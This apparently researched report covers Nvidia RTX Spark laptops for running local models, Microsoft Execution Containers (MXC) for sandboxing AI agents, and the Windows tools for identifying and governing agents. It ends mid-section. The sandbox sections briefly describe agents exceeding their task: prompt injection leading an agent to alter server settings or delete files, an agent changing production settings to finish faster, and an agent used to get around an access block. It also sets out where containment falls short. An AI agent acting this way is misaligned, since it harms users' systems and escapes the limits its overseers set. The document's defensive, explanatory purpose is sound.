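Microsoft sells the Surface Laptop Ultra with five amounts of memory, and only the largest, 128 GB, is enough for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. That version costs $5,899.99, more than twice the starting price of $2,599.99. Buyers of other companies' RTX Spark computers also need 128 GB to run the model, which is the most memory the chip supports.

### The N1X chip

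RTX Spark computers use the N1X, a chip that combines a CPU with an Nvidia GPU. Nvidia developed it with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips. Before the N1X, a Windows computer with an Nvidia GPU also needed a CPU from Intel or AMD, as Timm explains in *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*.

Ars Technica's *Nvidia RTX Spark comes to Windows PCs* (2026) gives the chip's main specifications: a 20-core Arm CPU, up to 6,144 GPU cores, and up to 128 GB of memory. The GPU belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, like its RTX 50 graphics cards. The chip also has an NPU. Nvidia also makes a slower version with 18 CPU cores and 5,120 GPU cores, which Microsoft uses in the cheapest Surface Laptop Ultra.

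Nvidia introduced the design in 2025 as the GB10 in the DGX Spark, which runs Linux. The DGX Spark also has a very fast network chip that lets owners link several machines. Nvidia left that chip out of the RTX Spark laptops, which saves space, power and money, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote*.

NVIDIA advertises up to 1 petaflop of AI performance, or a quadrillion calculations per second. Microsoft says on its product page that its own AI rating is "based on theoretical FP4 TOPS using the sparsity feature", which assumes 4-bit numbers and a technique that skips some of the calculations. Few programs get close to such a rating. It is also a poor guide to how fast a model generates text, which depends mainly on memory.

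### Why unified memory helps with large models

The N1X's CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, called unified memory, which is larger but slower than the separate memory on most graphics cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* compares the GB10 with the GeForce RTX 5070, a desktop card with a similar GPU. The card has 12 GB of memory that delivers 672 GB per second, while the GB10 has 128 GB that delivers 273 GB per second. CPU-Monkey lists a slightly higher speed for the N1X, 301 GB per second.

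Suppose a dense model has 53 GB of weights, the same as the compressed coding model. The RTX 5070 can hold only 12 GB. The PC has to keep the other 41 GB in its main memory and send them to the card for every token, over a connection that carries about 64 GB per second. That takes 0.64 seconds, so the model generates fewer than two tokens per second. The N1X can read all 53 GB directly in 0.18 seconds, which allows more than five tokens per second.

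The graphics card runs small models faster. Weights that take up 10 GB fit on the RTX 5070, which can read them 67 times per second, while the N1X can read them only 30 times. Unified memory is therefore worth paying for only if the user wants to run models that do not fit on an ordinary card. It best suits mixtures of experts, which read few of their weights for each token.

Adding memory does not make a model faster if the model already fits. StorageReview tested Dell's GB10 desktop with 64 GB and 128 GB of memory, and the two versions performed equally until a job used up the 58.8 GB available on the 64 GB version, according to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026).

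### Which Surface Laptop Ultra can run the coding model

Microsoft's *Surface Laptop Ultra* page lists versions with 24, 32, 48, 64 and 128 GB of memory. The prices below for the 24, 32 and 128 GB versions come from Windows Central's *Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark preorders are live*. The prices for the 48 and 64 GB versions are estimates.

| Memory | Price | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
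|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | $2,599 | No | No |
| 32 GB | $3,699.99 | No | Only with a short context and few other programs open |
| 48 GB | About $4,070 (estimate) | No | Yes |
| 64 GB | About $4,430 (estimate) | No | Yes, with a long context |
| 128 GB | $5,899.99 | Yes | Yes |

The 32 GB and 128 GB versions in the table have the same chip and 1 TB of storage, so the $2,200 price difference is for the extra 96 GB of memory, or about $23 per gigabyte. The estimates assume that Microsoft charges the same rate for the sizes in between.

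The coding model's weights alone are too large for the 48 GB version, and the model's memory use peaks at 75.5 GB, which is too much for the 64 GB version.

Microsoft advertises the laptop for models of "up to 120B parameters". At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size needs 60 GB of memory, so this claim also applies only to the most expensive version. The GPU cannot use all the memory in any version, as Microsoft acknowledges in a footnote.

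Buyers can replace the laptop's storage drive later but not its memory, so they need to choose the right amount of memory when they buy it. The cheapest version's memory and storage both make it a poor choice for local AI. TechRadar's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* criticizes its 512 GB drive, of which Windows takes up about 100 GB.

### The Dev Box and other companies' computers

Microsoft sells the $5,999 Surface RTX Spark Dev Box only in the United States, through its own website. Microsoft's *Building the next generation of devices for developers* (2026) presents it as a machine for long-running jobs and larger models, and for developers who would rather experiment locally than pay for every cloud call.

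It costs $99 more than the 128 GB laptop even though it has no screen, keyboard or battery. At that price, it probably also has 128 GB of memory, which it would need for the coding model, but buyers should confirm this before ordering. Its advantage over the laptop would be better cooling for jobs that run all night. By late November, StorageReview had tested two similar desktops from Asus and MSI but had not measured this one's speed.

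Other companies began selling RTX Spark laptops at the same time as Microsoft:

- Asus charges from $2,599 for the ProArt P14 and P16, the same as Microsoft, and offers up to 128 GB of memory, according to Stout, in *ASUS ProArt P16, P14 RTX Spark*.
- Dell's XPS 16 costs $3,799. Hunt (2026), in *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?*, also lists HP's OmniBook Ultra 16.
- MSI's Prestige N16 Flip AI+ costs between €3,449 and €7,999 in Germany, where the Surface Laptop Ultra starts at €2,899 (Timm, in *Preisübersicht*).
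- Lenovo supplied the 64 GB laptop on which a Microsoft employee tested Qwen3.8-27B.

Buyers who mainly want memory can also consider AMD. Small desktops with its Gorgon Halo chips already offered 192 GB in October (Amir, 2026, *Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field*). DeepSeek V4 Flash would need 109 GB at about 3 bits per weight, which would leave plenty for Windows and a long context. However, much AI software works best with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which AMD's chips do not support.

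The DGX Station machines from Dell and HP are far larger. They use Nvidia's GB300 chip, which Millward says brings data-center performance to a deskside computer. Nvidia designed the DGX Station with more than 700 GB of memory, so it could hold the 276 GB coding model without compression. Microsoft gave no prices in October, but the machines are for companies and laboratories rather than individual programmers.

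### How fast they run AI models

Reviewers agree that the N1X is good at local AI. *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (Chiappetta, 2026) called its AI and graphics performance class-leading. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* also praised its AI performance but was less positive about games.

StorageReview's measurements are more useful for comparing machines. The site ran Qwen3.8-27B, compressed to about 4 bits per weight, on four desktop computers that cost less than $6,000. The table shows how many tokens per second each one generated.

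| Computer | Memory bandwidth of its GPU | One request | Eight requests at once, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C (Intel graphics card) | 608 GB per second | 19.8 | 35.4 |
| Asus ProArt GR1X (RTX Spark) | 301 GB per second | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N (RTX Spark) | 301 GB per second | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dell Pro Precision with GB10, 64 GB | 273 GB per second | 11.0 | 35.3 |

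The operating systems and some of the test settings differed, so small gaps in speed mean little. The two RTX Spark machines, made by different companies, were almost equally fast, which suggests that the chip determined the result. For a single request, the computers rank in the same order by speed as by memory bandwidth. The Corsair, which costs $3,999.99, was about 50% faster than the Asus, but it can reach that speed only with models that fit on its graphics card.

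When the computer handles eight requests at once, each time it reads the weights it can use them for all eight. The Asus generated three times as many tokens in total, but each request received only 5 per second. This helps a programmer who leaves several agents working unattended, but not someone waiting for one answer.

The Microsoft employee ran the same model on the Lenovo laptop at about 27 tokens per second, twice StorageReview's speed, probably by using speculative decoding. At that speed, a 17,000-token task would take about 10 minutes instead of 22, so a buyer's choice of software matters as much as the choice of computer.

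The desktops have more power and better cooling than the laptops. Hunt and Bowden (2026), in *I tested NVIDIA’s RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC*, found that the Asus desktop generated AI images nearly 22% faster, at a significantly higher price. Bithrey (2026), in *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me*, also found its graphics faster than those of any laptop version. Programmers will probably see a smaller gain when running a language model, because generating images takes a lot of calculation, which produces heat, while a language model's speed depends more on how quickly it can read from memory.

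### Battery life, heat and noise

Microsoft measured up to 15 hours of video playback and 12 hours of web browsing on a preproduction Surface Laptop Ultra. It set the screen to 150 nits, which is fairly dim for a display that can reach 2,000 nits in its brightest areas.

Reviewers disagreed about the Surface Laptop Ultra's battery life. The battery lasted a working day for Barr (2026), in *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review*. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* concluded that battery life "could be better", Hellard (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI*, called it mediocre, and TechRadar was also disappointed. Most of these reviewers expected more from a machine at this price, but they didn't all use the laptop in the same way, and four reviews are too few to establish how long the battery lasts.

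None of these results shows how long the battery lasts while running a local model. Airlines restrict batteries above 100 watt-hours, so laptop makers rarely exceed that. A laptop with a 100 watt-hour battery that plays video for 15 hours draws less than 7 watts on average. If running a model raised that to 70 watts, the battery would last less than an hour and a half. A programmer could use the coding model on a flight, as Microsoft's airplane-mode demonstration suggested, but the battery probably wouldn't last through a long one.

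The laptop keeps nearly all its speed when unplugged, while many powerful laptops slow down considerably. Microsoft found that it retained an average of 99.6% of its plugged-in performance across 20 benchmarks, and Barr also praised its speed on battery power.

Tom's Hardware complained of "lots of fan noise". The laptop is also heavy for its size at 4.5 pounds, which Tom's Hardware attributes to the cooling the chip requires. It found nothing new to justify the price for people who do not run AI models. Barr liked the laptop much more and called it Microsoft's best yet, but did not recommend spending nearly $6,000 just to run an agent.

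### Running programs written for Intel and AMD processors

Most Windows programs consist of x86 instructions, the kind that Intel and AMD chips run. An Arm processor such as the N1X cannot run these instructions directly, but many popular programs now have Arm versions, largely because Qualcomm has sold Arm chips for Windows PCs for years.

For the rest, Windows includes an emulator called Prism, which translates blocks of x86 instructions into equivalent Arm instructions and runs them. It can save translated blocks to avoid repeating the work. Even so, Barr found that some demanding programs, especially games, took longer to load than on an x86 PC, and not only the first time.

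Emulation has limits:

- Prism does not translate drivers, the software that lets Windows control a device such as an old scanner or an audio interface. The device's maker has to supply an Arm version.
- A plug-in runs inside another program, so an x86 plug-in often will not load in the Arm version of that program.
- Some online games use anti-cheat software that works at the same deep level of Windows as a driver. If its maker does not support Arm, the game may refuse to start. Chiappetta lists this incompatibility among the platform's drawbacks.

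Microsoft advises customers to check drivers, plug-ins and older utilities before they buy. But Tom's Hardware found that Windows on Arm worked better on this laptop than ever before.

Chiappetta and Hellard both reported that the N1X has low single-core performance, which affects even programs with Arm versions. Many everyday tasks, such as starting a program or running a simple script, depend mostly on one core and gain little from the other 19. An agent that runs a project's tests one after another could therefore spend longer waiting for the CPU than buyers might expect from such an expensive machine.

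Programmers whose customers use Intel and AMD computers can build and run x86 programs on the laptop through Prism. They still need a real x86 machine to check a program's speed and any drivers it installs.

### What the memory shortage adds to the price

RTX Spark computers went on sale during a memory shortage caused by demand from AI data centers. In early December, Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, citing the market researcher IDC, that supply agreements and AI orders took up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expected PC shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026.

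The shortage affects local AI more than most uses of a PC because large models need so much memory. Nvidia responded to the high prices by introducing a DGX Spark with 64 GB, half the original amount, ComputerBase reported. This version is cheaper, but it can't run the large models that were the main reason to buy the machine.

The shortage's effect on the Surface Laptop Ultra's price is harder to determine. Memory accounts for at least $2,200 of the 128 GB version's price, or 37%, but computer makers charged far more for extra memory than it cost them even when it was plentiful. Retailers had barely reduced the price by late November, when TechRadar's review linked to an Amazon offer of $2,537 for the cheapest version. IDC expected PC shipments to fall again in 2027, so the 128 GB version may not be much cheaper next year.

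## How Microsoft Execution Containers confine an agent

Windows normally gives a program the same rights as the person who starts it. This is convenient for a word processor, which opens the files its user picks, but an agent decides for itself what to open and run. An agent that a programmer starts to fix a web page could also read the programmer's tax returns, use saved passwords or send data to any website.

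Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) describes an agent that only needs to read a server's settings. A planning mistake or a prompt injection (text hidden in a file or web page that an agent mistakes for instructions) might cause it to change those settings or delete files it had no reason to open.

A user could tell the agent to leave the settings alone, but models don't always follow instructions. Microsoft's October 7 post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, starts from the principle that an agent "cannot be its own security authority", so something outside the agent has to enforce its limits. MXC is Microsoft's software for doing that.

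### Why agents need a different kind of sandbox

A sandbox limits a program to certain files, connections and devices. Phones run every app in one, and browsers use sandboxes to keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. The developer of a phone app knows in advance what the app will need, such as the camera, so the same limits can apply for as long as the app runs.

Microsoft argues that older sandboxes suit agents poorly because an agent's needs change with each tool call. To update a website, for example, an agent may read the project, download a software package, and run a program it has just written. Only the download needs the internet, but a single sandbox that permits all three steps would also give the new, unchecked program internet access.

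With MXC, a developer can run each step in its own container with its own rules. Some containers can also stay open for several steps, which saves the time of setting up a new one for each.

Before MXC, agent developers had to assemble their own sandboxes. In *MXC Internals*, Holmwood (2026) compared the code that Microsoft published in June with earlier systems. OpenAI's coding agent Codex used sandboxing features of macOS and Linux, while Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran inside a complete Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. With MXC, Microsoft supplies the sandbox, and other companies can build it into their agents.

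### From a policy to a running program

MXC combines a format for writing policies, a program that starts containers, and packages of ready-made code that developers can add to their agents. Together they work as follows:

1. The developer writes a policy in JSON, a text format for structured data. The policy lists the files a program may read or change, the network destinations it may contact, and whether it may use the clipboard and the screen. The developer also supplies the command to run and can set a time limit.
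2. MXC selects the container. The developer can name a type or accept the default for the operating system.
3. MXC translates the policy into the operating system's own controls and starts the program inside the container.
4. While the program runs, the operating system refuses requests that the controls don't allow.
5. MXC returns the program's output, any error messages and an exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded.

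If the policy doesn't mention the network or the clipboard, the program gets neither. Holmwood found that MXC blocked both by default in June.

The agent cannot edit the policy to gain more access. On Windows, the default container also cannot give a program rights that the user lacks. A program inside the container can open a file only if both the user and the container have permission.

When the operating system refuses a request, the program usually receives an error such as "access denied". If the agent's software passes this error to the model, the agent can explain what stopped it, ask the user for more access, or find another way to finish the task within its limits. But "access denied" alone doesn't show whether the developer protected the file on purpose or forgot to list it, so asking the user is often the better choice.

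CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) advises developers to treat refusals and timeouts as normal results, and to stop the task if the computer cannot provide the container it needs. Running the command without a container would complete the task, but without the protection.

### Microsoft's website example

Microsoft illustrates the idea with a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the website's repository, the folder that contains its code, and use the tools that build and test the site. It may also have to read the settings of the production server, the one that real visitors use, to understand how the site runs, but it should not change them.

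Without enforced limits, the agent might break the live site by changing the server's settings to finish its task faster, even if no one has attacked the agent. Microsoft acknowledges in its post that such a change can be "reasonable from the agent's perspective".

The following policy would set the right limits for a program that the agent runs. The folders are invented. The field names follow CodeReport Global's example for version 1.0, except for "readwritePaths", which Microsoft used in the June preview:

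```json
{
  "command": "node update-site.js",
  "filesystem": {
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\work\\website"],
    "readonlyPaths": [
      "C:\\work\\server-settings",
      "C:\\Program Files\\nodejs"
    ]
  },
  "network": { "egress": { "default": "deny" } },
  "timeoutMs": 600000
}
```

The program may change the website's folder but may only read the server's settings and the development tools. The policy blocks outgoing network traffic ("egress"). The time limit of 600,000 milliseconds stops the program after ten minutes.

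| What the program tries to do | Result on Windows |
|---|---|
| Rewrite a page of the website | Allowed, because the folder is writable |
| Read the server's settings | Allowed |
| Change the server's settings | Refused, because the folder is read-only |
| Open a tax return in the user's Documents folder | Refused, because the policy does not list the folder |
| Download a software package | Refused, because the policy blocks the network |
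| Delete every page of the website | Allowed, because the folder is writable |

The blocked download could be a nuisance, since many projects fetch packages while they build, but the developer could allow the one site that supplies them. The last row is more serious because the program needs permission to change the website, and Windows cannot distinguish a useful change from a disastrous one.

This policy confines one program and leaves the agent outside the container, where it can still contact a cloud model. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes the same arrangement for coding agents, which run in the user's session while their tool calls and code can run in containers. Developers can also put the entire agent in a container, but an agent that relies on a cloud model would then need permission to reach that model over the network.

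### Containers on Windows, macOS and Linux

A container's strength depends largely on whether the program inside shares a kernel with the rest of the computer. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to files and hardware. A process container is a restricted program on the ordinary kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel could affect the rest of the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier, but it usually takes longer to start and needs more memory. This can matter on a PC that is also running a large local model.

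| System | Container | How it separates the program | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Process container (default) | Restricted process, shared kernel | Stable |
| Windows | Isolation session | Separate user account | Experimental in June; unclear in October |
| Windows | WSL container | Linux container in a small virtual machine | Experimental in June; unclear in October |
| Windows | Windows Sandbox | Disposable Windows virtual machine | Experimental in June; unclear in October |
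| Windows and Linux | NanVix micro-VM | Very small virtual machine | Experimental |
| Windows and Linux | Hyperlight | Very small virtual machine for Python code | Experimental |
| Linux | Bubblewrap (default) | Restricted process, shared kernel | Stable |
| Linux | LXC | Complete Linux environment, shared kernel | Stable |
| macOS | Seatbelt (default) | Restricted process, shared kernel | Experimental in June, supported by October |

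Accounts from October differ on which Windows containers are experimental. Spcnet.it marked only the two kinds of micro-VM as experimental, while CodeReport Global's summary could be read as including the isolation session and the WSL container too. Developers should check Microsoft's current documentation before relying on any of these.

#### The default container on Windows

The process container builds on AppContainer, an older Windows feature for restricting apps. A program in an AppContainer starts with almost no access, and MXC grants the access that the policy allows.

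According to Holmwood's account of the June code, MXC creates the program in a paused state, attaches the restrictions on its use of the screen, and only then lets it run. It also gives the program a fresh set of environment variables, the named values that programs inherit when they start. Developers often keep passwords for online services in their existing variables, so copying those into the container could reveal secrets the program doesn't need.

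Besides limiting what the program can see, the screen policy can stop it from reading the clipboard, simulating typing or mouse clicks, changing the display settings or shutting down the PC. In the June code, network rules applied only to the container, so blocking a website for an agent did not block it for the user's browser.

Two PCs could run the same policy through different mechanisms. Holmwood found that MXC had three ways of building the process container and chose the strongest one the PC supported. In the newest, MXC passes the whole policy to Windows in one call, and Windows builds the container. In the most basic, MXC temporarily changes the permissions on the user's real files and has to restore them afterward.

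#### Separate accounts and virtual machines

For an isolation session, Windows creates a separate user account for the agent. The agent cannot automatically open the person's profile, settings or saved secrets, much as one family member cannot open another's files on a shared PC. The developer has to share each folder the agent needs. In June, Microsoft added a filter to prevent developers from sharing entire drives and important system folders, because access to a folder also gave access to everything inside it.

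Windows Sandbox provides a whole temporary copy of Windows with its own files and network connection. In theory, the user can discard it after each task. But in the June preview, MXC reused the same virtual machine for several tasks, so one program's changes could still be there for the next.

The Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) container runs Linux software on a Windows PC. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* that Microsoft released the container feature to all users in September. MXC uses that feature and adds the agent's policy.

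The micro-VMs are meant to give the protection of a full virtual machine while being smaller. NanVix works on copies of the permitted folders and copies changed files back after the program ends normally. Hyperlight runs Python code and returns to a clean saved state before each run, so nothing remains from the previous one. Both designs suit an agent that writes many short programs, but they were still experimental in October.

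#### The same policy on different systems

One policy format works on Windows, macOS and Linux, which saves developers from writing a sandbox for each. But the operating systems offer different controls, so the same policy can have different effects.

In the June code, the default Linux container started with read-only access to the whole file system, while the Windows container started with almost no access. If the policy did not mention a tax return, a program in the Windows container could not have opened it, but a developer on Linux might have had to deny access explicitly. The macOS version could not limit a program to particular websites. Most other limits applied whether or not the program cooperated, but some network rules on Windows and Linux depended on its cooperation.

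Microsoft was still filling such gaps before the release. In June, it warned in the project's documentation that the Windows version did not yet support lists of denied folders or filtering by website. Spcnet.it described both features as part of MXC's policies in October, but CodeReport Global still advised developers to test the exact operating system and container they plan to use, because support varies.

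### Version 1.0 and the agents that use it

Microsoft released MXC 1.0 on October 7, with packages for Rust, C# on .NET, and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The June preview had a package only for TypeScript, a language closely related to JavaScript. Developers who use other languages can start a container from the command line. MXC is open source under the MIT license, so outsiders can inspect the code and companies can include it in their own products.

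On Windows, the process container requires Windows 11 version 24H2 or later. It doesn't need an RTX Spark computer or a local model, so MXC is one of the few parts of the October plan that works on an ordinary Windows 11 PC.

GitHub Copilot's local sandbox is the clearest example of MXC in a finished product. It confines commands that Copilot runs from its command-line tool, the Copilot app and some sessions in VS Code. It can also confine some helper programs that connect Copilot to other tools or analyze code. GitHub doesn't charge extra for it.

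Spcnet.it lists several other products that already support MXC:

- OpenAI's Codex
- Replit, a service for building software with AI
- LM Studio, an app for running local models
- Unsloth's software for local models

Anthropic planned to support the containers in Claude Code, and the AI search company Perplexity, the file-storage company Box and the maker of the agent Manus also planned to add support. 快科技's report on the release, *Windows要好好管AI了！微软正式发布MXC* (2026), also named OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Nvidia's OpenShell, software for running agents.

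An agent that supports MXC might use it for only some commands, or leave it off until the user turns it on. Codex also has its own sandbox controls for Windows, macOS and Linux, which *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described in November. A user who wants protection can look for the setting in the agent and check which of its actions the sandbox covers.

### What a container cannot prevent

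A container only limits where an agent can do harm. Within its container, the website agent could delete every page, publish the wrong prices or introduce a security flaw into the site's code. The developer still needs a backup and has to review the changes before publishing them.

MXC also enforces whatever policy it receives, even a bad one. A developer in a hurry might give the agent access to the whole user folder to avoid error messages, which would make the tax returns readable again. In June, Microsoft warned that some policies generated by MXC's own code were "overly permissive" and promised to correct them before a wider release.

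Writing a good policy is hard because developers may not know every file that their tools use. A policy that omits one can break the build, and each failure tempts the developer to allow more than necessary. MXC has an audit mode that records which resources a program tries to use, so the developer can base the policy on real behavior. The developer still has to review the log carefully, because if the program opened a private folder during the test, copying the log into the policy would approve that access permanently. Audit mode also turns off the sandbox's protection, so developers should use it only with code they trust.

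Online accounts are largely outside MXC's control. If the production server's settings were in an online control panel and the agent had an administrator's password for it, the read-only folder in the example policy wouldn't protect them. MXC could block the connection to the control panel, but if the agent needed that connection to read the settings, the account's permissions would determine whether the agent could also change them. It would be safer to give the agent a separate account that can only read the settings.

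An agent still needs some passwords. Varlock's *MXC (Windows)*, the instructions for a tool that protects passwords, says that MXC does not manage credentials, but it can send a program's web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program on the same PC. Varlock uses this to give the agent placeholders instead of the real passwords.

Finally, MXC confines only agents whose developers have added it. Any other agent a user installs normally still runs with the user's full rights. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) described in November how companies can set MXC policies through Intune, but those policies cover only supported agents. Microsoft's claim that Windows is the most secure platform for agents therefore depends heavily on how many developers adopt MXC and how well they use it.

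### How outsiders judge MXC

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave MXC the strongest endorsement at the October event. He predicted that it would "revolutionize how agents are built and deployed" and said, "Without it, nonstarter", Millward reported. Huang has an interest in the plan's success because Nvidia makes the chip in the computers Microsoft was promoting. He also overlooked how widely people used agents before MXC, some of them in other sandboxes. MXC could make good sandboxing much easier for developers to add, which would be valuable even if it didn't revolutionize agents.

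Holmwood's review is more useful because it looks at the code. He found that the operating system's kernel enforces many of MXC's limits, that access is generally off by default, and that Microsoft's programmers openly documented the weaknesses they knew about. He also noted that nothing in the design is specific to AI, so a company could use MXC to confine a plug-in or code that a stranger contributes to a software project. Holmwood described how Microsoft built the containers but did not test whether they would withstand an attack.

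InfoQ (2026) reported that some other early commentators hesitated to treat the preview as a finished security product. Crabbox's *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, the documentation for a tool that runs commands inside MXC, told users not to rely on it in production as a security boundary, which is a barrier that should hold even against hostile code. Microsoft had given the same advice in June, writing that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently".

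In June, TIC's en la Web's *Los contenedores de Microsoft para agentes de IA suenan bien* (2026) raised the broader objection that a container doesn't fix an agent's intentions. Its author, who works with small businesses, also asked who would set the rules and pay to maintain them.

In its October post, Microsoft addresses the first point with a boundary that is supposed to hold whatever the model decides, so it doesn't depend on judging the model's intentions. On the second point, Microsoft leaves the rules to developers and companies' IT administrators. That is reasonable for a large company with a security team, but a small business will probably depend on whatever policy the agent's developer supplies and may have no one who can tell whether it is too permissive.

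Microsoft considers version 1.0 ready for general use, which addresses some of the criticism of the preview. As CodeReport Global pointed out, that is Microsoft's own judgment and not a security certification. As of early December, no outsider appears to have published a thorough security test of it. A company that wants to run untrusted code in MXC should check whether the June warning still applies to its chosen container and, if it does, keep valuable data off the machine.

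## How companies identify and manage agents on Windows

MXC can limit one agent on one PC. A company with hundreds of employees also has to know which agents they run, apply the same limits to every agent, and work out afterward who did what. Microsoft is extending the services that companies already use to manage employees and their computers so they also cover agents.

These services work fully only on managed PCs, which a company enrolls in a service such as Intune to set rules that employees cannot change. On an unmanaged PC, such as a home computer, the owner chooses the agents and sets their limits.

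### Why an agent needs its own identity

When an employee signs in to a work account, Microsoft's identity service, Entra, issues digital passes that let her programs use the mail server, the customer database and other services. An agent that she starts can often use the same passes. If it opens 4,000 customer records in ten minutes, the database's log shows her name, so an investigator cannot tell from the log whether she wanted the records or the agent opened them by mistake. If the security team blocks her account to stop the agent, she also loses access to her email.

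Conditional Access, part of Entra, can deny an employee access to company data if their PC breaks the company's rules. Nair pointed out that the employee might then ask an agent to fetch the same information from the inbox, which could bypass the block.

An agent with its own identity appears in the log under its own name. An administrator can give it fewer rights than the employee has and withdraw them without affecting the employee's. In Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*, Mitch Ashley of the research firm Futurum called this attribution "the load-bearing element" of Microsoft's design. Ashley reasoned that because MXC was not yet a security boundary in June, it mattered more which identity an agent used and what that identity could reach. But neither an identity nor a container prevents an agent from making mistakes within its limits.

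### How Entra identifies agents

The separation between agents and people is clearest when an agent has its own computer. Windows 365 for Agents runs agents on PCs in Microsoft's cloud, and each agent has its own Entra Agent ID. Microsoft says that the agent proves its identity with cryptographic credentials, so there is no password to steal, and that audit logs distinguish its actions from a person's.

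On an employee's own PC, an MXC isolation session runs under a separate account. Windows gives that account either a local ID or an identity backed by Entra, and attributes all of the container's actions to that identity.

Coding agents are harder to separate because they usually run in the programmer's own session. Microsoft describes tagging the processes that such an agent starts and the passes it uses. The agent would still work within the programmer's account, but the tags would let a service treat its requests differently from the programmer's.

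In *Ignite 2025* (2025), Microsoft promised that agents in the Agent Workspace would have their own identities. On October 7, 2026, Davuluri listed distinct identities among the new foundations of Windows, as Millward reported. In its post on MXC that day, however, Microsoft said only that Windows would "soon" let Entra help distinguish agents from users. At Ignite in November, Microsoft (2026) announced controls that restrict a risky local agent without restricting the employee's own access. Their general release was still unconfirmed in early December.

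Microsoft is further along in identifying agents that run on other companies' cloud platforms. Once a customer connects a supported platform, such as one from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Salesforce, its agents automatically receive Entra Agent IDs. Microsoft expected to finish that rollout in December.

### What each management tool does

Intune sets rules on devices. It can limit what an approved agent may reach and mark a PC that contains an unapproved one.

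Agent 365 is a central register of a company's agents. It can show who owns an agent, where it came from and which tools it uses. To find agents on Windows PCs, it combines information from Intune, Entra and Microsoft's security software, Defender. Companies have registered more than 50 million agents since Microsoft launched the service in May, but that figure includes agents in the cloud, not just those on PCs.

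Defender looks for attacks and other dangerous behavior. Its runtime protection for local agents can record suspicious actions (Audit mode) or stop them (Block mode). Nair (2026) explains in *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* that the PC must be connected to Defender for Endpoint and have Microsoft's antivirus running in active mode. A company that uses another maker's antivirus may therefore have to change its setup first.

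Companies use Purview to protect data by labeling confidential files and detecting when someone sends them to the wrong place. For agents on cloud PCs, Purview covers data governance and compliance, while Defender covers threats.

The tools do not yet cover the same agents. This table compares the first agents Microsoft named for Intune's containment policy with the Defender list Burgerhout compiled at Ignite.

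| Agent | Intune containment policy | Defender runtime protection |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Codex CLI | Yes | Not listed |
| Claude Code | Not among the first agents | Yes |
| OpenClaw | Not among the first agents | Yes, through network traffic |

Of these four, only GitHub Copilot CLI had both kinds of protection.

### From a company's policy to a refused request

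The new Intune policy sets an upper limit on what an agent in an MXC container can do. Suppose a company wants its programmers to use GitHub Copilot CLI to work on its website but wants to keep the agent away from stored passwords. The settings below follow Nair's walkthrough and Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026), but the folders and task are invented.

1. In Intune's "Endpoint security" section, the administrator opens "Agent containment (Preview)" and creates a policy.
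2. She sets the website's folder to read-write, the server's settings to read-only and the credentials folder to deny. She allows connections between programs on the same PC but blocks external ones.
3. She applies the policy to Copilot CLI. She could also have chosen every known agent that supports MXC.
4. A programmer asks Copilot why the website cannot reach its database. Copilot writes a script to check the stored password and asks Windows for a container that can read the credentials folder.
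5. Windows compares the request with the policy and refuses it, then returns enough information for the agent to adjust.
6. Copilot requests a container without that folder, checks the server's settings instead, and asks the programmer to verify the password herself.

The company also needs a record of the refusal, ideally one that names the PC, the programmer, the agent, the folder and the policy. In October, *Microsoft Execution Containers* said that Agent 365 would soon let IT teams monitor local agents and manage their containers. In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether refusals under the new policy already appeared there. During a trial, an administrator should trigger a refusal on purpose to check where it appears and whether the entry names the agent or only the programmer.

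### When company and developer policies conflict

A developer uses a policy to request access for a particular task, and the company's policy limits how much access can be granted. The next table shows how this rule applies to several requests.

| The agent requests | The company allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to the website | Read-write | Granted as read-only |
| Read-write access to the website | Read-write | Granted |
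| Read-write access to the server's settings | Read-only | Refused; the agent can ask for read-only |
| Read-only access to the credentials | Deny | Refused |
| No network access | External connections | Granted without network access |
| External connections | Connections within the PC only | Refused |

A company can make an agent's limits stricter but cannot give it access that its developer never requested. Strict limits can also stop an agent from working. If a developer always requests the whole user folder and the company's limits don't allow that, Windows will block the request every time until the developer narrows it.

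Administrators can reduce such surprises by observing an agent before they enforce any controls. The learning and permissive mode allows this, and Burgerhout thought it deserved more attention than it was getting. The mode was generally available at Ignite, although the controls were still in preview.

The policy at first covers only process containers, MXC's default type on Windows. Windows makes the comparison only when an agent asks for a container, so the ceiling does not limit commands the agent runs outside one. In June, Microsoft wrote that companies would be able to require MXC isolation through Intune.

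### Agents the company has not approved

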